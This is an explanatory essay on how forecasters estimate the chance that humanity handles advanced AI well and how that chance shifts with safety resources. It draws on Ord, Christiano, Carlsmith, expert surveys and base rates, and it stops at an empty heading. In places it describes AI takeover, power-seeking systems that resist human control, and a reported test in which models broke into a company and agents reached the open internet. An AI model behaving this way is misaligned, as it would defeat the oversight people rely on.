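# Estimating the chance that humanity handles advanced AI well, and how that chance changes with resources

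## What is being estimated, and what counts as a resource

Advanced AI means, roughly, computer systems that match or outperform people at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and many of the people who study it think the result could be very good for humanity or permanently bad. Philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters have tried to estimate the probability of the good outcome. This forecast is unusual because the event has never happened and will happen at most once, but people who allocate money, researchers, computing power or political attention have to decide anyway. They need to estimate both the chance that things go well and how much that chance would change if they put more or less into safety. The size of the change is harder to estimate and often matters more to them, because spending money on a large risk does little good if nobody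 can reduce it.

Success means that humanity develops advanced AI without an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

### A probability for something that happens once

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe from advanced AI at 10% is reporting a degree of belief. They are about as confident of catastrophe as they would be of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. An insurer can base a driver's 5% chance of a crash this year on the records of thousands of similar drivers, but nobody has a sample of civilisations that built advanced AI. Two well-informed people can therefore hold different probabilities with no count to show who is right, and new evidence can change both. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether such an estimate was right. One can check a forecaster's calibration on other questions, by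 seeing whether about a tenth of the things they call 10% likely happen, and hope that the skill carries over.

The best-known estimate comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in ten. He explained the figure that year in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He gave about a 50% chance that somebody creates something more intelligent than humanity this century, close to the typical view of AI experts at the time, and, if that happens, about a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10%.

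The 20% is mostly judgment. Ord starts from the view that the chance of losing control, once such a system exists, is between 5% and 95%, and he notes that people working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what humans actually want) find it extremely difficult. His 20% is an average over a broad range of values that a much better informed person might settle on. It helps to keep the two factors separate because one can change without the other. A reader who keeps Ord's 20% but now puts the chance of such AI this century at 90% gets an overall risk of 18%, nearly double Ord's.

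Ord asks readers to treat his numbers as orders of magnitude that could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low. For AI, that means anything from about 3% to 30%. A forum essay, MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, calls even this surprisingly confident for such a topic, and the complaint seems fair. One reader replied that a factor of 3 is simply what rounding to the nearest power of ten implies, since the halfway point on a logarithmic scale is √10, or about 3.16. Either way, the figure is too coarse to show a change of one percentage point, so anyone who wants to know what extra resources would do has to estimate the change directly instead of comparing an old rounded baseline with a new one.

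### How the definition of success moves the figure

In 2023 Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, split the question of how likely "a really bad outcome" was into narrower ones. He defined an AI takeover as a world governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people. He defined powerful AI as AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

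| Outcome | Christiano's probability in 2023 | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build; 7% from smarter systems that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% additional extinction; 15% other ways of going wrong |

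So the same person, on the same day, put the chance of success at 78%, 80% or 54%, depending on what counted as failure. The first two figures are close but refer to quite different outcomes, because half of his takeover probability falls in cases where most people survive.

The definition of existential catastrophe given above does not settle which figure to use either. Takeover plus additional extinction comes to 31%, which leaves 69% for success. But the last 15 points cover things like a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments that nobody can undo, and humanity driving itself crazy during a period of very fast change. Whether these count as a permanent loss of control depends on how the term is defined, and that choice can change the estimate by up to 15 percentage points, far more than anybody expects from a single grant.

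These numbers are one researcher's guesses from 2023, and they have lasted less well than Christiano's way of dividing the question. He told readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, said he might give 50% one day and 66% or 33% on another, and described only the 15% as even related to his day job.

People still confuse these outcomes. A question on the forum LessWrong, *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?*, treats Ord's one in ten estimate as the chance of extinction. His estimate is the chance that humanity loses its future because of AI, whether or not people survive. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he was not claiming AI is an extinction risk, since even an AI that went badly wrong might have reasons to keep people around.

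It is less clear which causes his figure covers. Ord concentrates on an AI system that seizes control, then mentions a gradual shift to an AI-run world and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems as further threats. MichaelA could not tell whether the one in ten includes these. If it does not, and their risk is not negligible, Ord's total estimate of the risk from AI would be higher than one in ten.

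The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe differently again, as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. This definition excludes a takeover that kills no one but includes a disaster that kills a sixth of humanity, even if civilisation recovers completely. The estimated risk also depends on the end date. The median expert in the survey, told to assume rapid AI progress, gave a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

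### Reading P(success | R)

Let R stand for the resources that go into making AI safe. P(success | R) is then the probability of success given that R stands at some stated level; the vertical bar reads as "given". This is a conditional estimate. The baseline probability is the estimate on the assumption that effort follows its expected course. Since nobody knows that course exactly, a careful estimator averages over several:

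P(success) = Σ P(success | r) × P(r)

where r runs over the possible levels of effort. Take some invented numbers. Effort turns out weak with probability 25%, middling with 50% and strong with 25%, and the chance of success in those cases is 70%, 90% and 96%. The average is 0.175 + 0.45 + 0.24 = 86.5%. That is lower than the 90% for the middling course, because weak effort costs more than strong effort gains. A person who reports 86.5% and a person who reports 90% may agree about everything.

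The word "given" can also blur the difference between changing a risk and learning more about it. Ord's February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, describes two pieces of good news about climate change. People cut emissions below their earlier path, which lowered the risk. Scientists also narrowed the likely range for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. That finding showed that the worst cases had been less likely all along, but it didn't change the risk itself.

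With AI, learning that resources have risen can lower the estimated chance of success, even if raising them would increase it. Suppose a funder hears that every large developer has tripled its safety budget. The money presumably helps, but the funder may also suspect that the developers have seen something alarming, and may end up more worried than before. For a decision about spending, R has to mean a level of resources that somebody brings about without changing the underlying difficulty of the problem. Statisticians write this as do(R) instead of R.

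Changes in probability also need a unit, either percentage points or a share of the starting risk. A programme that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9% removes one percentage point, or a tenth of the risk. Removing a tenth of the risk is five points if the risk starts at 50%, and a fifth of a point if it starts at 2%. If extra work removes a roughly constant share of the risk, the starting level matters for a budget, because the same programme removes five times as many points at 10% as at 2%. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the right course of action differs little between those two levels, which holds for the decision to take the problem seriously but, under that assumption, not for a budget.

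Total and marginal effects differ even more. In the discussion of his 2023 figures, Christiano guessed that the chance of takeover by AI systems humans build would be about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it, against 15% with the efforts he expected. By those guesses, the total effect of the effort is 35 percentage points. Dividing that by everything spent gives an average effect, which is a poor guide to the marginal effect of the next million dollars. Speaking about climate protest, Ord remarked that it is very hard for the million-and-first person on the streets to make a difference. When asked how far his numbers depended on alignment research, Christiano replied that they had little to do with current work and mostly reflected how unclear it is whether the problem is hard.

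Total effects also can't simply be added together. Ord makes this point about risk factors, which are conditions, such as great-power war, that raise other risks. Removing one factor leaves less risk for the removal of others to eliminate, so the reductions calculated for each factor overlap. Resources can overlap in the same way. If either good regulation or good research alone would prevent a given disaster, crediting each with the full benefit counts it twice.

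"No effort" is hard to define. Christiano doubted that the condition was fully coherent, because a company that wants a product customers can rely on will do some safety work without calling it that. One person who replied to him put the risk above 95% if whatever governance people tried turned out to be insufficient. That condition describes whether the effort worked, so it partly assumes the outcome being estimated. A conditional estimate is only useful for planning if the condition is something people can choose, such as a sum of money or a law.

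### The effort already inside a baseline

The most common mistake with these numbers is to read a baseline as the risk if nobody acts. People especially misread Ord's one in ten this way. He writes in the book that his estimates "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together" and start taking the risks very seriously, so they allow for a serious response without taking it for granted. His estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed that concern and resources would stay where they were. He thought those higher numbers would mislead, because people will probably respond as the dangers grow.

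Ord gave no business-as-usual figure for AI in that passage. He compared the total risk from all causes, which he puts at one in six, to Russian roulette. Humanity was heading for a game with two bullets in the gun, and he expects it to remove one before pulling the trigger. Read literally, this means he expects humanity's response to halve the total risk, from one in three to one in six. The comparison doesn't justify assuming that the risk from AI alone would also halve.

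Suppose a one-in-ten estimate of the risk already takes into account the effort people are expected to make. A campaigner who says a serious international response would halve that risk is counting part of the response twice, and a sceptic who treats one in ten as the risk of doing nothing is understating that risk. If the expected effort includes a funder's own grants, making those grants doesn't change the estimate. The funder can judge what they are worth by comparing the estimate with the risk if the funder stopped making them.

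Effort also depends on the danger. Ord discussed with 80,000 Hours the argument that an obvious risk may be small, because nobody would switch on a machine that was sure to ruin them. He gives it some weight but not much. States built nuclear arsenals knowing what the weapons could do, and when developers disagree about the size of a risk, those who think it is small are the ones who go ahead.

In the 2024 talk, Ord declined to issue new figures because the old ones were rounded and none had moved far enough to change. He called the picture for AI mixed, since the shift to language models had both good and bad effects, racing between companies was bad, and governance had improved. The Generalist's *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, a podcast page from June 2025, still gives his total for all causes as roughly one in six. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, he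 said that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away, but a hundred-year estimate is too coarse to reflect that view. Because Ord had already counted on people responding, news of a government taking AI risk seriously is a reason to lower his figure only if the response is better than he expected.

### The kinds of resource

R includes at least money, researchers, computing power, calendar time, AI labour and political will, and nobody can trade one for another at a fixed rate.

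Money is the closest thing to a common unit for resources because it pays for both salaries and chips, but turning it into skilled people takes time. Ord describes how funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction collapsed when the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of it, left the field. Experts had to look for other careers. The field would need years to replace their experience, even though a new donor could replace the money within weeks.

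Safety researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models, and they compete for it with colleagues who are training more capable ones. A laboratory that gets computing power from a corporate partner can also lose some of its freedom to wait. Ord points out that language models need so much computing power that a nonprofit can no longer run a leading laboratory, and that previously cautious laboratories came to depend on corporate partners who want products quickly and more say over the agenda.

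Money and staff can't fully replace calendar time. Ten researchers working for one year can't do everything one researcher could do in ten, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and extra researchers don't make legislatures act faster. The time available to a cautious developer is its lead, meaning the months it can delay before a rival catches up, and the rival can shorten that lead without affecting the developer's budget. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. A large effort does occasionally shorten the time needed. Before Covid, a new vaccine usually took many years to develop, and experts expected a Covid vaccine to take at least a couple, but researchers had several ready within a year. It was far from clear beforehand that this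 was possible, so a plan for AI that relies on a similar surprise is a gamble.

AI labour is safety research done by AI systems. It may become very plentiful, though most plentiful late, when the systems are most capable and the least time remains. It also uses computing power, and somebody must check the work because the systems may not be trustworthy. Since the same systems can help build more capable AI, extra AI labour can lower the chance of success if developers assign it to the wrong task.

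Political will is how much cost and delay governments and companies will accept to lower the risk. It can rise and fall quickly. Ord concluded from Covid that people unite around a common threat for a few months before polarisation sets in, and that even a catastrophe on that scale led to disappointing spending on defence against future pandemics. On AI, he described a remarkable shift in the sixteen months before his talk, including American export controls on chips and a declaration on AI safety by 28 countries and the EU. Much of the public concern behind that shift followed the release of ChatGPT, which was not funded by any safety budget.

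The effect of each of these resources probably depends on the others, rather than simply adding to theirs. For example, a safety method can't help a system if it arrives a month too late, or if every developer thinks it is too expensive to use. Estimating the effect of "doubling the effort" therefore requires specifying which resource doubles and what happens to the rest.

### A well-posed question

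Before answering, or before using somebody else's answer, it is worth checking four things.

1. Which outcome counts as failure? In particular, does a takeover that most people survive count, and does a war that AI made possible?
2. By what date? "This century" and "within ten years of powerful AI" can give very different figures.
3. At what level of effort, in which resource, and does that level already include the asker's own contribution?
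4. Compared with what? The alternative may be the expected course, a small change from it, or no effort at all.

"What are the odds that AI goes well?" meets none of these requirements. A question that meets them all is "What is the chance that AI systems permanently take control from humanity by 2050 if funding for technical safety research runs at twice its expected level from 2027, compared with the chance if it runs at the expected level, with everyone else free to react?" Nobody can answer this with much confidence, but people who answer it differently are at least disagreeing about AI rather than about what the question means.

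## Reaching a baseline probability

Estimators reach a baseline by asking experts, by breaking the outcome into steps and multiplying their probabilities, or by looking up how often comparable things happened in the past. Their estimates range from about one in ten thousand to more than a half. Part of that spread reflects disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from differences in whom the estimators asked and which outcomes they counted.

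### Asking people who work on existential risk

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine of them agreed to make their answers public. These answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but nine people said 70% or more, which pulls the mean above the median.

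The question did not mention AI. One respondent said that most of his probability came from things like nuclear war after a civilisational collapse, so the figure is, if anything, too high for AI alone. People also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not say humanity had been disempowered if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no present-day humans were around.

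The larger problem is selection, because people who think the risk is tiny, or who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be a century away, rarely make a career of reducing that risk. The median attendee gave even odds of AGI by 2033. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, gave them memos by prominent people who held those ideas, polled them, and then presented the result as what leaders of the field think. He guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos got attention, and that many people had probably answered before reading any. This answers the complaint about the memos fairly well, but doesn't address the guest list. Another critic would have preferred to hear from the few sharpest dissenters in each school of thought,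 such as campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers, because averaging over sixty guests hides their views.

Attendees also rated whether each area should get more or fewer resources, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They wanted more work on AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state (+0.78, with 43 of 59 asking for more), and on making the long-run future better (+0.51). Takeover by misaligned AI, the risk most people associate with this community, averaged −0.14, and almost all of that preference for less work came from people who expected AGI after 2032. When asked to pick up to three sub-fields for significantly more investment, respondents favoured advocacy, policy and corporate campaigning. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. There was broad agreement across the memos that the field lacks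 talented people more than money.

So people who put the risk at 25% can still want slightly less spent on a large part of it. This is consistent if they think others already cover that part, or that more money wouldn't help. It could also be an artefact, because some respondents may have imagined dividing a fixed budget and others a growing one. Either way, their answers don't show by how many percentage points more spending would change the risk.

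Survey estimates of existential risk from AI can depend heavily on who responds. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median attendee at a public event at Harvard chose the 40–60% band before the event began, while AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question in 2023. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led people to leave out any attempt to slow or regulate AI, and AI had progressed for two years between the surveys. But the tenfold gap is probably due mostly to who chose to attend.

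### Asking AI researchers

A sample of people who publish on AI avoids the worst of this, because it doesn't select people for being worried. The research group AI Impacts surveyed such people in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023, got 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

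The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania quotes quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% from what looks like the same survey, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The 2023 answers were just as scattered, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%.

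The wording of the question also affects the answers. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how they were asked. The 2024 answers about timing contain a stranger inconsistency. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when every occupation would be automated, the even-odds date was 2098. AI Impacts isn't sure why. Since researchers' answers to two such similar questions differed by 56 years, they probably don't hold a precise view about extinction either.

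The respondents know how AI systems work, but that doesn't mean they can forecast what societies will do with them. Nine in ten of those invited did not reply, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are under-represented because those companies now publish less in the venues it draws on. The answers are also old, and respondents were revising their views quickly. The date by which they gave even odds of machines outdoing people at every task was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. In December 2024, 34% preferred faster development and 34% slower. By November 2026, a new survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) found that more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The questions differ, but the risk estimates have probably changed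 over that period too.

The figure of 10% comes up often, and Ord gave it too, but these estimates may not be independent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, which is far closer agreement than any group of humans has reached. Kauk thinks the models are mostly repeating published numbers, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. People read published numbers too, so estimates from ten researchers who have all seen the same poll are weaker evidence than ten independent estimates.

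### Why sceptics and worried experts stay apart

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether informed people would come to agree if they argued for long enough. It brought together experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range forecasting questions. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, even though the institute paid for persuasive arguments. Leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero, individual estimates ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

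One explanation was that many participants had barely encountered the arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, tested this in the spring of 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven worried experts spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. The median sceptic put in 80 hours. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though each side could summarise the other's case well.

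Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. These three now expected more effort to go into the problem, but they may not have changed their view of how hard it is.

The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two groups' estimates closer together. For each candidate, people estimated the chance of a catastrophe if the answer was yes and if it was no. Those estimates were used to calculate how far apart a sceptic and a worried expert should expect to be once they both know the answer. The best question for closing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the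 median pair, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

Even the answer to a relevant question can change a forecast only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a fairly informative question. A worried participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks a reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. His estimate drops to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. So by his own estimate, there is an 80% chance that the answer will move his forecast by less than five points.

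Sceptics said that real demonstrations would sway them more than theory. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article describes hundreds of agents coordinating to reach the open internet. This is much closer to the evidence the sceptics wanted than anything they had in 2023, although it isn't the self-copying and evasion of shutdown specified in the METR question.

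The forecasters' track record so far does not settle whom to believe. In 2025 the institute scored the tournament questions that had come due. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and accuracy on these questions had no visible relation to how much long-run risk a person saw. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from two companies reached it in July 2025.

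This counts somewhat against the sceptics, who relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two groups in the 2023 study hardly differed on how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried expert gave 88%. The groups disagreed about how common dangerous goals would be, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond. A forecaster's record on mathematics benchmarks is almost no guide to their judgement on those questions.

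The baseline also depends on how a study defines catastrophe. In the 2023 study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that holds population or world output at a tiny fraction of today's for a million years. A future in which people live comfortably under permanent AI rule would not count, so the sceptics' 0.12% is the wrong baseline for the chance that humanity loses control of its future. When the institute asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including deep falls in population or wellbeing, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

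### Multiplying through a chain of premises

A forecaster who splits the outcome into steps at least shows where the final number comes from. In his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered systems that outperform people at powerful tasks such as science or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help those plans. To estimate the chance that such systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, he gave each step a probability, assuming that all earlier steps had come true.

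| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
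| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Someone ten points more pessimistic than Carlsmith on each of the first five steps gets 12%, and someone ten points more optimistic gets 1.8%. Their totals differ almost sevenfold, even though the two would sound much alike on any single step. Carlsmith got results from about 0.1% to 40% when he used his own low and high values throughout. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

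The best-known objection to this method is that long chains push the answer down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast for Donald Trump, who went on to win the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive to become the nominee, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%.

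One mistake is to estimate a step without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. A candidate who has passed three stages is evidently stronger than he looked, so his chance of passing the fourth should no longer be put at 50%. Similarly, anyone estimating Carlsmith's fifth step has to imagine living in a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, which means that safety methods and institutions have failed badly. Reluctance to give high probabilities also distorts the result. Few people like to put 95% on a claim about 2070, and 80% feels modest, but six steps at 95% multiply to 74%, while six at 80% multiply to 26%. The chain also covers only one way AI could cause disaster. It leaves out terrorists with an AI-designed virus, for example, so Carlsmith's 5% should not be treated as the total risk from AI.

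A chain can still be useful, because if every conditional probability is right, the product is right, however many steps there are. A quick check is to merge some steps and estimate their combined probability directly. Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth steps together come to 10.4%. Someone might accept each of his numbers but, if asked directly, give a 30% chance that AI ends up disempowering humanity once there are strong incentives to deploy it. That answer implies a total of about 15%, so they ought to work out which of the two estimates they believe.

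### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the exercise around and ask how humanity might come through. They find four ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
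- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy it.

Each of the four is a layer of protection, and disaster happens only if they all fail. The three philosophers see problems with every layer. AI keeps attracting talent and money, which makes a plateau unlikely. Developers are in a race, so a ban would require nearly everyone to agree against their own interest. AI systems and people may compete for the same resources, and humans will try to control the systems, which gives the systems a reason to resist. Oversight has to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful, and people can make it only so reliable.

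The risk is the layers' chances of failure multiplied together, where each chance assumes that the earlier layers have failed. The paper uses five imaginary people as examples.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
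| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on the chance that each layer fails, so their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply that factor to the chance of survival, which is 99.99% for the optimist and 34% for the pessimist, a factor of about three. They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working. That person's estimate of the risk runs from 32% to 81%. The paper miscalculates the lower figure as 24%.

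They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Suppose the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, which they regard as generous. To keep the total risk under 5%, alignment and oversight must succeed more than 75% of the time in the remaining cases. A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still think 75% is reasonable, and only the arguments about the layers themselves bear on whether it is.

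This way of counting could mislead in two ways. First, leaving out a way to survive makes the risk estimate too high. The paper mentions several unusual ones, such as a stable stalemate between rival AI systems, and suggests adding a category for other stories. But adding a fifth layer with even odds halves everyone's risk estimate, and an optimist could always think of a sixth. Second, the framing tends to shift the burden of proof. The paper openly asks sceptics to explain how humanity survives, while sceptics are used to demanding an explanation of how it dies. Someone who finds all speculative stories a little implausible will get a low risk from Carlsmith's list and a high one from this list.

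Their time frame also raises the figure, because it covers a few thousand years, and a ban or a scientific barrier would have to hold far longer than if the period ended in 2100. But they do not count a loss of political control that leaves people free in their private lives, so their "destruction" is narrower than the failure such a baseline usually has to cover.

Bad conditioning is at least as dangerous here as in a chain of premises. Suppose there are four layers, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each layer has a 90% chance of working if the problem is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Somebody who considers each layer separately will correctly give it a 50% chance of failing, but will then multiply the four chances and get a risk of 6.25%. The true risk is the average of 0.01% (if the problem is easy) and 65.61% (if it is hard), or about 33%. Once the first layer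 has failed, the problem is probably hard, so the second layer has only an 18% chance of working. If that fails too, the third has an 11% chance, and if all three fail, the fourth has a 10% chance. This matters in practice because the layers do share causes of failure. For example, the paper points out that conflict between AI and people would undermine both alignment and oversight.

### Looking for comparable cases

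Forecasters usually like to begin with a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened, and then adjust. The trouble with superhuman AI is knowing what it is similar to. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried six kinds of comparison and recorded two quantities where he could, the chance of human extinction and the share of humanity's current resources that AI would end up controlling. His weighted averages over fifty years look like this:

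| Comparison | Extinction | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | |
| Governments and corporations | | 20% |

Overall, he puts the chance of extinction by 2070 between one in ten thousand and one in six, and the chance of AI control over resources between 5% and 60%, with averages of roughly 16% to 26%. He expects the existential risk to lie somewhere between the two ranges, because extinction leaves out permanent disempowerment, while control over resources includes outcomes that are fine. The 60% therefore isn't a 60% chance of takeover. Some of these figures come from the share of work that machines might automate, and a person can still own an automated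 factory and decide what it makes.

Choosing a base rate takes a lot of judgment. About half of all large animal species died out shortly after humans reached them. If AI resembles humans, that suggests a base rate of 50%. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and the other seven have wiped out none. Averaged over great apes, the figure is 6.25%, and averaged over some 450 species of primate, it is about 0.1%. Freitas-Groff uses all of these. Averaging treats AI as a random new ape or primate, but people who worry about AI do so because they expect it to resemble humans in particular.

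Inventions raise a different difficulty, because none has ever caused human extinction. To avoid concluding that the risk is zero, he starts from a standard assumption for rare events (a Beta(½, ½) prior), under which the estimate after n harmless cases is 0.5/(n + 1). Seven harmless inventions give 6.25%, and eighty-one give 0.6%. His estimates cover almost exactly that range. The estimate therefore depends on choices such as whether to count nuclear weapons and nuclear power as one threatening invention or two.

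Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the comparison that suits it, and everyone ends up arguing from intuition again. Yudkowsky objects that people invoke the outside view to end conversations. Freitas-Groff replies that base rates should start a conversation, that some comparisons are clearly better than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. He gives the most weight to the comparison with new species, then to the comparison with known extinction threats.

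The last of his replies seems the strongest, and the disagreement between sceptics and worried experts in 2023 supports it. The sceptics started from a world that usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the large mammals that vanished when humans arrived. Eight weeks of argument about METR's evaluations and AI goals may have changed their views so little because each group had already chosen its comparison class. Still, an exercise whose estimates range from 0.01% to 60% can't supply a baseline by itself. It is better at showing that history doesn't imply either negligible risk or near-certain doom.

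### Where resources can enter

A base rate doesn't show how the chance of handling advanced AI well changes with resources. The extinction of the mammoths, for example, provides no evidence of how much safety work would reduce the risk, because no such work was done. Product defects are a partial exception, since firms and regulators spend different amounts on testing, but drugs and cars are a poor guide to AI in most other ways.

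In most surveys, by contrast, the answers already include some expected effort, as Ord's one in ten does, and nobody knows how much. Pollsters can fix this by stating how much effort to assume. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate risks under a scenario called Business as Usual, and they gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. "Catastrophic" there begins somewhere above a million deaths, far short of existential. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a 2021 survey of 44 people that asked, among other things, about harm from too little safety research. But a survey gives no reason to think that respondents have any method for estimating risk under a stated condition.

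Decomposition lets an estimate account for resources, because people can spend money to change a particular factor. If research halves Carlsmith's third probability, from 40% to 20%, his total falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. With survival stories, one can compare how much a better safety method reduces the risk under different views. Raising oversight's chance of success by ten percentage points lowers the risk by a tenth of the probability that the other three layers all fail. That reduction is 7.3 percentage points for the pessimist, 3.6 for the alignment fan, 1.25 for the moderate optimist, and only 0.01 for the strong optimist, who would do better to spend the money elsewhere. Cappelen and colleagues say in a footnote that the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy may be more useful for decisions than the overall probability they calculate.

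However, work on one factor can change the others. The same paper describes a scenario in which a system in 2030 could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Nobody is alarmed, research continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, there might have been a ban. The paper doesn't recommend allowing such disasters, and it acknowledges that the size of the effect is hard to estimate. Its cultural plateau fan starts at a risk of 47.9%. A programme that doubles the chance of successful oversight from 10% to 20% lowers this to 42.6%. But if the programme also makes accidents rare enough to cut the chance of a ban from 30% to 20%, the risk becomes 48.6%, slightly higher than it was without the programme.

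## Asking how the probability changes with effort

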